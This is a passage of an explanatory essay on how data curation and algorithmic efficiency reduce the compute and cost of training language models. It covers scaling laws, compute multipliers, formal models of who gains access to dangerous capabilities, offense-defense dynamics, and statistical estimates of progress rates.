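# Data curation, cheaper AI training and who can build dangerous models

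## Training compute, data curation and how efficiency is measured

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, by running a very large number of arithmetic operations over a very large amount of text. The number of operations largely determines the cost of training. The number needed to reach any fixed level of ability has been falling from year to year, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and better ways to choose and clean the training text (data curation). This helps university groups and small companies, but it could also let more actors train models with dangerous abilities, including some who should not. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026) wrote that soon after leading models become good enough to help novices develop biological weapons, the novices might have enough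 computing power to train such models themselves. Ho's scenario assumes that many actors can easily copy the new methods, and Ho thought the outcome would depend on how fast the required computation falls.

### From parameters and tokens to dollars

A model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine its output. It trains on text split into tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than an English word. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The training program feeds the model general text, compares its predictions with the tokens that come next, computes an error score called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn a text predictor into a usable assistant or agent through worked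 examples, feedback on answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the behavior that succeeded.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total count of them. (FLOP per second, the speed of a chip, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar abbreviation.) For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual approximation is

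C = 6ND

which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits to 2022 work on dividing up a training budget. The 6 is a sum. Producing a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. The formula ignores some smaller costs, and for models that activate only part of their parameters on each token, N has to be the active part.

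Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip (a GPU), has a stated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. At that speed, the run takes about 29,000 GPU-hours, or a little under five days on 256 chips. The speed is the least certain number in this calculation. Engineers usually report it as a share of the manufacturer's peak, but *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that stated peaks depend on numerical precision and reporting conditions, which makes them an unreliable baseline for comparing systems.

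At $2 per GPU-hour the run would cost about $58,000, but that price is out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. By 28 November 2026 the implied rental price had reached $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which would make the run cost about $86,000. The estimate also varies with the type of price used. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so the same run would cost roughly $80,000 at the first price and $103,000 at the second. In 2026 the price of an operation rose while the number of operations needed for a given result fell, so the two should be accounted for separately.

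Leading models take far more compute to train. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which is nearly 100 times as many as in the example. It gives about 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, over 1,000 times as many. Both figures cover only the final run and, like the example's, exclude salaries, failed runs, preliminary experiments and data collection.

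### Scaling laws and the compute multiplier

Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. Researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A/C^α

L∞ is a floor, the unpredictability that remains in text however large the model, and α sets how quickly the loss falls towards it as compute increases. Subtracting the floor from the loss and plotting the result against compute on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line. The exponent α is small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated it at about 0.054 in a version without a floor, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 12%. The slope varies between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such a law as a local fit to data.

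The curve assumes that the compute budget is split sensibly between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into a larger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, so changing the split alone made training more efficient.

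The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter example uses 143. A developer following the rule would spend the same 4.2 × 10²² FLOP training a model of about 19 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens, which should reach a lower loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately depart from the rule because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

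An efficiency gain shifts the whole curve to the left, so that every level of loss takes less compute. The size of the shift is called the compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method uses compute C/f(C) to match the result that the old method reaches with compute C.

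Suppose a curation method has a multiplier of 3 at the scale of the example. The developer can then match the original model with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, for example by training the same 7 billion parameters on a third of a trillion tokens. The run takes about 9,700 GPU-hours and costs about $29,000 instead of $86,000. Alternatively, the developer can spend the full $86,000 and get what the old method would have delivered for about $258,000, provided the multiplier is still 3 at that larger scale. Researchers call actual compute times the multiplier effective compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a threefold gain cuts the cost of matching an old result by two-thirds but lowers the loss at a fixed budget by only about 6%. That 6% doesn't measure the gain in usefulness, because small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do. The same discovery can therefore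 matter differently to a newcomer with a fixed goal and a laboratory with a fixed budget.

To measure a multiplier, researchers use each method to train models of increasing size, then compare the curves of loss against compute. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) did this in *LeRoPE* for a small change in how a model represents token positions. They trained models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, joined the final losses into one curve per method, and for each new model read off how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. The multiplier was about 1.07 at the smallest size and 1.034 at the largest. The effect is tiny and most of the runs used a single random seed, though repeated runs at 217 million parameters also showed the improvement. This decline illustrates why the multiplier is written as f(C) rather than f, because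 a gain can shrink or grow with scale and a multiplier measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

Multiplying the efficiency gains from a list of published improvements will also probably overstate progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of well-known improvements against an older type of network, separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined gain was a factor of 7.9.

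Changes to the data are also hard to evaluate by loss, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on encyclopedia-like prose will do well on similar prose. Studies of curation therefore often compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *FLUX* (2026), which introduces a curation pipeline of that name, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM, an existing curated corpus, needed 1.227 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach an average score of 50.48%. With data from the FLUX pipeline, it needed 8.044 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach that score, a saving of 34.4%, or a multiplier of about 1.5. A multiplier means little without its baseline, since DCLM was already carefully filtered and the multiplier would presumably be larger against raw web text.

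### What data curators do

Ho suspects that most of the recent efficiency gains come from better data rather than better algorithms, but admits that the numbers may not add up. The training data comes mostly from web crawls, which are copies of billions of pages. Several groups have published curated versions, including DCLM, FineWeb, RedPajama, Dolma and Nemotron-CC. According to *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), such corpora can improve the trade-off between quality and compute as much as choices of architecture or scale.

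Curators begin by extracting the article text from each web page's HTML code, which also contains menus, advertisements, cookie notices and lists of links. An extraction program that is too lax leaves some of this material in the training data, while one that is too strict removes useful tables, formulas or program code.

They then remove duplicates, since the same press release or licence text can appear on thousands of sites. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each document. Finding near-copies, which differ by a date or a headline, requires comparing overlapping runs of words. *FLUX* lists duplication, noise and low-information text among the things that waste training and can make it unstable.

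Filtering discards documents that are unlikely to help. Simple rules remove pages that are mostly symbols or repeated lines. A quality filter, often a small trained classifier, then scores the remaining documents and drops those below a cut-off. Developers have to decide what counts as quality, and a filter that favours textbook prose will lose informal language, dialects and some specialist material.

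Mixing sets the share of training data that comes from each source, such as web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other languages. *UberWeb* (2026), from DatologyAI, describes a training schedule that gave 7.75% of all tokens to curated text in 13 languages, or about 6 billion tokens per language. It reports higher accuracy for a given amount of compute. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in that result.

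Curators also rewrite or generate text. A language model can turn a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation, or write exercises with solutions on a subject that the web covers poorly. When that model is stronger than the one being trained, the practice begins to overlap with distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Some of the saving then depends on compute that someone else has already used.

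Data curation saves compute because C = 6ND counts tokens regardless of their content, so a cookie notice takes as much compute to process as an equally long passage from a chemistry textbook. If 60% of a trillion tokens taught the model nothing useful, leaving them out would cut the compute by 60%, a multiplier of 2.5. Real corpora do not divide so neatly into useful and useless text. Running filters and generating text also take compute that 6ND leaves out, although a curator can reuse the finished corpus for many models.

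How much curation can help depends on the task. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish curation that only speeds up learning from curation that improves the best result a model can reach. They argue that curation can improve the best result only when the uncurated training data differs from the target data, on which the model is judged, in a way that curation can correct. They trained 160-million-parameter models on text from seven sources, comparing equal shares with mixes chosen by five optimisation methods. They scored the models by perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, for which lower is better. When the target also weighted the seven sources equally, one method led by 3.5 points partway through training, but all five finished between 19.66 and 20.17, against 19.71 for equal shares. When the target was a web source absent from the training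 data, the optimised mixes finished between 40.2 and 41.1, against 49.19 for equal shares. Models with 1.1 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading models, showed a similar contrast.

If data curation only speeds up learning, the loss curves with and without it approach the same floor. Both curves are almost flat near that floor, so the difference in loss shrinks even if the compute multiplier stays constant. The disappearance of a lead in the final score is therefore weak evidence that curation has stopped saving compute. If curation lowers the floor, the multiplier grows without limit as the old method approaches its own floor, because no amount of compute can take the old method below it.

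### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts both better algorithms and better data. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two rates that the term covers. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to repeat an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast improved methods raise the best capability attainable with the largest budgets.

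Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier progress, given release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what an earlier year's methods would have achieved with today's training compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate the scaling law.

The two rates can differ. Once a strong model exists, others can distil it. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the early language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capability for 3% of its training compute. That is a multiplier of more than 30 for a follower, but it depended on somebody having trained BERT first and did not raise the best attainable result. Competitors also learn from a successful model that a goal is achievable, and often learn part of the method. Conversely, a technique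 that helps only in very large training runs advances the frontier without helping a small laboratory.

Access depends mainly on catch-up progress. An actor with a modest budget who wants one particular dangerous capability needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world. Frontier progress affects when a well-funded developer first reaches that capability, and catch-up progress then determines how soon everyone else can. The Llama run used 30.84 million H100 hours, which cost about $91 million at the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour. If the compute needed to match the result fell threefold each year, a rate chosen only for easy arithmetic, the cost would be $3.4 million after three years and about $370,000 after five. Published estimates of the real rate differ widely, and even modest differences compound into very different costs over five years.

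Training compute is also only part of the cost of a capability. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost, but that reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, shift much of that cost to running the model. A model could then be cheap to train but expensive to run. The same commenter conceded that this would offer little protection in the worst cases, because the tasks that models could do at the time cost so little that the expense would hardly have mattered if any of them had been catastrophically risky.

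## Formal models of who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given capability, but it also lets those already ahead go further. Researchers have built simple mathematical models to work out how these effects combine. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether getting more performance from the same data would reduce the advantage of the companies that hold the most data. Later work applies the same reasoning to compute.

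### Access and performance effects

Tucker and colleagues model a machine learning system as a function f that maps a quantity of training data d to the system's performance f(d). They assume that more data always helps, so f(d′) > f(d) whenever d′ > d. They also assume diminishing returns beyond some quantity of data, so that an extra batch of fixed size adds less the more data the system already has. They leave out the cost of computation.

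They then write a gain in data efficiency as a change to f, in three ways:

- f(d + c), with c > 0. Every developer gets the equivalent of c extra data. This form suits transfer learning, in which a developer reuses what a model learned from other data, and it suits simulated data.
- f(ad), with a > 1. Each item of data does the work of a items. This form suits better sensors and methods that pick out the most informative examples.
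- f(g(d)), where g is any continuous, increasing function with g(d) > d. This general form includes the other two.

Who benefits depends partly on whether the gain multiplies each developer's data by a factor a or adds a fixed amount c. If c is worth a million documents, a start-up with a million documents doubles its supply, while an incumbent with a billion gains 0.1%. If a = 2, both double their supply. A quality filter that every developer can run on its own text is roughly a multiplier, while a free, ready-made corpus is closer to a fixed addition.

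The general form implies both an access effect and a performance effect. Because g is continuous and g(d) > d, some smaller quantity d′ satisfies g(d′) ≥ d. A developer with only d′ can therefore match the performance that used to require d, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer still using d now gets f(g(d)), which is higher than f(d). On a graph of performance against data, the two effects are the same shift of the curve, measured horizontally and vertically. Neither requires diminishing returns, which affect only how much each developer gains.

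### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried the argument over from data to money spent on compute. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware. Those operations yield performance f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Together:

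p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so each year a fixed investment buys more performance and a fixed level of performance costs less. The equation has no separate term for data curation, which would act through f_a.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, measured directly by metrics such as test loss, from its capability, or what it can do in the world. They suppose that a model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold, and they compare three kinds of actor with constant budgets: large compute investors, companies that spend moderately, and individuals or academic groups. The large investors cross the threshold first, followed by the companies and then the individuals and academic groups, by which time the large investors are well past it. If Capability X is dangerous, a few large developers will usually reach it first, and many others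 will be able to reproduce it later.

Large investors may not always be the first to discover a dangerous capability. Training AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train the language model GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar specialised tools could help with the design of biological weapons. A small laboratory might build such a tool before any large investor does. Large investors may also release a model before noticing that it has a dangerous capability.

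The order of arrival follows from very weak assumptions, essentially that performance rises with money and with time. These assumptions are too weak to determine how many years separate the arrivals. The curves that Pilz and colleagues draw are sketches, so any dates have to come from measured or assumed rates.

Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train in year 0 and that efficiency, counting hardware and methods together, improves by a factor of k each year. After t years the cost is $1 billion / kᵗ, so an actor with budget B can afford it after

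t = ln($1 billion / B) / ln k

At a fivefold yearly improvement, an actor with $100 million gets there after 1.4 years and one with $1 million after 4.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster rates. Its last two columns show what the leader can train when the $1 million actor gets there, measured by what that model would have cost in year 0.

| Yearly efficiency gain | $100 million actor arrives | $1 million actor arrives | Leader's model by then, constant $1 billion budget | Leader's model by then, budget tripling each year |
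|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| 5× | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | $1 trillion | $112 trillion |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | $1 trillion | $13 trillion |

With constant budgets, the leader's advantage in effective compute equals the ratio of the budgets, whatever the value of k. The leader has 1,000 times the effective compute of the $1 million actor and 10 times that of the $100 million actor. Faster progress shortens the wait but doesn't change these ratios. With the scaling exponent of 0.054 from the previous section, a thousandfold advantage in compute lowers the loss by about 31%.

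The dates also rest on the assumption that every actor trains its own model. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, others can have the capability immediately.

### Growing budgets and performance ceilings

Leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in companies' AI investment between 2013 and 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. In the example, a growing budget helps the leader most when efficiency improves slowly, because more years pass before the others reach the original capability. That row of the table should not be taken as a forecast, since it has the leader spending $1 trillion on a training run in year 6.3. Growth in the leader's spending doesn't delay the others, because the dates when they reach the original capability depend only on their own budgets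 and on k.

Whether a large lead in compute remains a large lead in ability is a separate matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it does not. They compare a leader whose spending grows by a factor g_i each year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (g_h) and better algorithms (g_a). If C₀ is the compute that both start with, the difference in their losses after t years is

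ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)ᵗ C₀]^−α − A[(g_a g_h g_i)ᵗ C₀]^−α

The scaling law has the same floor for both developers, so it cancels out of the difference between their losses. That difference starts at zero, grows while the leader pulls away, and then shrinks as both losses approach the floor. With α = 0.155, g_h = 1.4, g_a = 2.8 and g_i = 3.57, it peaks a little over three years after the start. With an older, smaller estimate of α, it peaks at about ten years. In the model, the losses eventually converge with either estimate, but the timing depends heavily on α. The evidence from released models was mixed. Models at a fixed price of use had moved much closer to the best, but a rough comparison using parameter count as a proxy for training budget suggested that the gap was constant or growing.

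The argument also depends on both developers training models to predict the same fixed body of human text. The three researchers say they are unsure whether it holds for models trained on synthetic data or with reinforcement learning, which can change what a model learns as well as how well it learns it.

A ceiling on performance has a similar effect to diminishing returns. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved accuracy little since. Pilz and colleagues conclude that followers catch up wherever there is such a ceiling. But a system whose score is near the ceiling can still become more useful. Tucker and colleagues point out that a seemingly minor increase in a system's success rate, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the expected number of tasks completed before the first error from 99 to 999.

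Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned this observation into a theorem. The team includes all three authors of the meek-models paper, and its result limits their earlier conclusion. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, and let effective compute grow by a factor b each year for the leader and by a smaller factor a for the follower. The gap closes if

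P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

for every such a and b. Any measure with an upper limit meets this condition, since both developers approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit meets it, given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows, only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Taking one logarithm turns bᵗC₀ and aᵗC₀ into quantities that grow in proportion to t, whose ratio settles at log b / log a. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. A measure that grows like log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap, and one that grows faster leaves at least as much.

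Benchmark scores converge because they cannot exceed 100%. The leader keeps its advantage in the length of task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate, which has no obvious limit. Chess shows both patterns. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a larger budget no longer matters for beating humans, but engines may still keep improving against one another.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold, for example when it can reliably guide a novice through key steps towards a weapon. Anyone with such a model keeps that capability even if the leading developer continues to advance. Other aspects of an attack, such as its speed or the number of targets it can hit, may have no upper limit.

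Scores can also converge while the delay between developers grows. In an illustration by Fogelson and colleagues, the fixed-budget developer follows the leader's path at about 0.55 times the leader's speed, so it reaches the leader's year-5 level in year 9 and the leader's year-10 level in year 18. Nearly equal test scores can hide this delay because the two models differ mostly on tasks outside the test.

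### Secret methods, scarce data and winner-take-all markets

The analysis so far has assumed that every actor has the same methods, but Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers hire many of the best researchers, design some of their own chips and have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

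*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how unequal access is. It relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score, much more than the 7.5-fold gain that all developers shared over the period. In the example with a fivefold yearly rate, an actor 61 times less efficient than the leader would wait another 2.6 years.

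The factor of 61 reflects better datasets and stronger "teacher" models as well as secret technique, and an outsider may be able to buy or copy some of those datasets and models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute, which suggests that the largest developers owe their lead mainly to their budgets. The compute figures for several of those models are outside estimates, but scale remained the main driver of frontier gains when the team left them out. Fogelson and colleagues find that secrecy delays followers, but that as long as some progress is shared, the gap still closes eventually on any measure with an upper limit.

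Followers may also depend on the leader for their progress. The models above assume that efficiency improves by itself, whereas *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that improves through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap each month. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan fitted the model so that this takes 12 months, and in that calibration diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the outset. The 12 months is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so it is not evidence about real developers. The model does show that arrival dates like those in the table could be later if the leader slowed down.

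Direct evidence for this kind of diffusion is scarce. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. But once the analysis controls for the quality of a developer's previous model, a stronger rival does not predict a stronger next model. Diminishing returns could produce that pattern without any copying, though the data are not enough to identify the cause.

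A shortage of data would weaken the link between compute and performance. Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has enough training data, but they cite a 2022 forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. If one company then held most of the good data, cheaper compute would help everyone else less.

Better use of data could ease such a shortage or make owning data more valuable, depending on the form of the gain. Under f(d + c), an extra item of data is worth less than before, because each developer is further along a flattening curve. Under f(ad), an extra item is worth a × f′(ad), where f′ is the slope of the curve. Tucker and colleagues take this to be higher than before, but their assumptions also allow curves for which it isn't. If performance rises with the logarithm of data, the value of an extra item doesn't change. If loss falls towards a floor as a power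 of the amount of data, as it usually does for language models, the value of an extra item drops and the gap between data-rich and data-poor developers shrinks. Curation that multiplies the effective amount of everyone's text should therefore narrow that gap for language models, provided that everyone can use it.

In a winner-take-all market, cheaper training may not change which company wins, because an improvement available to everyone leaves the ranking of developers as it was. Tucker and colleagues add that large companies often earn more from the same improvement, since a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users. Pilz and colleagues mention customers locked in to one supplier, and contests such as algorithmic trading, where the competitor with a tiny advantage gets most of the reward. These points apply to profit much more than to misuse, for which a model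 only has to be good enough. Relative performance matters again when attackers face defenders who also use AI.

### Attackers and defenders

When more people can train a model with a dangerous capability, more of them will have bad intentions, but defenders gain access too. For example, automated searches for software flaws help both intruders trying to break in and programmers trying to fix the flaws first. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the net effect on misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence in the domain, how quickly defenders adopt new measures, and which side's abilities grow faster. Pilz and colleagues add that large investors could use their stronger models, and their capacity to run many copies, to protect others against people who misuse weaker models. The performance effect would then provide the defence against threats that the access effect creates.

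Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and study what happens when both increase together. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growth in investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. The attacker exploits gaps in the defence until the defender has invested enough to close nearly all of them.

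In a simplified model, improving both sides' ability to find software flaws helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use 100 × q × (1 − q) flaws on average, which is 9 when q is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9.

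The reassuring half of this result holds only if defenders keep up with attackers. If the attacker's probability rises to 0.9 while the defender's stays at 0.1, the number of usable flaws goes from 9 to 81. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection about organisations that are slow to invest in security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. It notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, a constraint that attackers don't face.

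In some domains, no realistic level of investment lets the defender cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe think their conditions are unlikely to hold for missile defence. Pilz and colleagues are most concerned about biotechnology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In that case, a better model doesn't protect the defender, and wider access adds to the risk with little to offset it. For similar reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying the experience of software security to AI research in general. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but this benefit depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway.

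Adversaries and defenders may also gain access at different speeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that restricts access to a powerful model while others look for a substitute by training their own, stealing one or using a rival's. Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a yearly rate λ_S and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70, adversaries wait 1.05 years and defenders 1.43. Adversaries get access sooner on average exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Restriction may still be worthwhile in that case, because a unit of capability may do more harm in an adversary's hands than it prevents in a defender's.

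Cheaper training would raise both rates, because training is one way to get a substitute, and would shift the balance towards whichever side could make better use of the savings. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who have few ways to get a substitute while access is restricted. They would gain most once individuals could afford to train one.

A defence helps only once it is in place. In the example, the $1 million actor's first model comes 6.3 years after the leader's if training costs fall threefold a year, 4.3 years after if they fall fivefold and 2.3 years after if they fall twentyfold. A defence that took three years to build and deploy would be ready in time at the two slower rates but too late at the fastest.

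## Estimates from released models of how fast compute requirements fall

The waiting times in the previous section depended on an assumed yearly rate of improvement. Researchers measure how much of that rate comes from better algorithms and data by studying released models. Compute, algorithms and data all improved over the same period, so researchers have to separate their effects statistically.

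Researchers use released models to estimate how fast compute requirements fall in two ways. They can fit one equation to all the models, with capability as a function of compute and date. Or they can pick a fixed score and track how the least compute any model has used to reach it falls over time. The estimates that Anson Ho collected in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI range from about a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold fall per year, including their margins of error.

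### Fitting one equation to many models

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They began with a scaling law that treats parameters and tokens separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, and the other two terms shrink as a model gets more parameters N or more training tokens D. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year. For a model from year Y, with Y₀ as a reference year, they replaced N and D with effective quantities:

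N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A numerical search then found the constants that best reproduced the measured losses. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rates α′ and β′ add up to the growth rate of effective compute, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years. For two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but released two years apart, the equation attributes the expected difference in loss to two years of progress.

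The team gathered over 400 models with known results on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. About 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023, had all the details needed for the analysis. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, since models from one paper are not independent evidence. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year, which later writers usually round to threefold.

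The margin of error around this figure widened between versions. The first version gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or yearly falls of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. Ho's review lists the wider range as a 95% interval and attributes it to updated data. That range allows for both slow and extremely fast progress around the often-quoted threefold rate. The estimate also covers only pretraining and only the period before the first reasoning models.

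The data also could not show what form the progress took. Versions of the equation in which the exponents changed over time, so that gains depend on scale, predicted the left-out models almost as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual equation is wrong because gains do depend on scale, with most progress so far favouring large training runs.

Another problem is that the equation assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out how the estimate is biased if methods differ and developers consider their own methods when choosing budgets. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes to the data improvements that came from the methods, and the estimate of progress is too low. But laboratories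 with better methods might instead decide that they can win with less data, which would make the estimate too high.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and generated artificial losses with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between skill and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ in skill, which Whitfill had to assume.

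Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of a year divided by the effect of data, so too small a value of β would inflate it, in this case by a factor of about nine. Applying that correction to the overall growth rate would turn a 2.7-fold yearly fall in compute requirements into one of about 1.1-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the sizes of the models it covers. Ho, a lead author of that study, later described the critique as potentially "devastating".

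Loss on Wikipedia text is also a narrow measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put many benchmarks on a single scale. This works because the benchmarks overlap: if some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results link the two tests and every other model that has taken either. The team then described each model's capability as

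C = k log F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, on the reasoning that models within a generation differ mainly in compute. With k fixed, they could calculate b for all the other models and see how fast it rose.

The result depends heavily on k. If b rises by 8 points a year and ten times the compute adds 10 points, a year of progress is equivalent to about 6 times the compute (10^0.8). If ten times the compute adds only 6 points, the same year is equivalent to about 21 times the compute. The main estimate was sixfold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the family of models used for k, and the team acknowledged that much of the uncertainty came from k.

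Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Ho's review gives their estimate as a threefold fall in compute requirements each year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. Under OpenAI's compute projection, they forecast that models will complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued. If they are right, we can't assume that a rate measured during a boom in compute spending will hold after the boom ends.

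Mertens and colleagues dealt with part of the problem of unequal skill by giving each major developer its own term. They converted each MMLU-Pro score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period + developer + remainder

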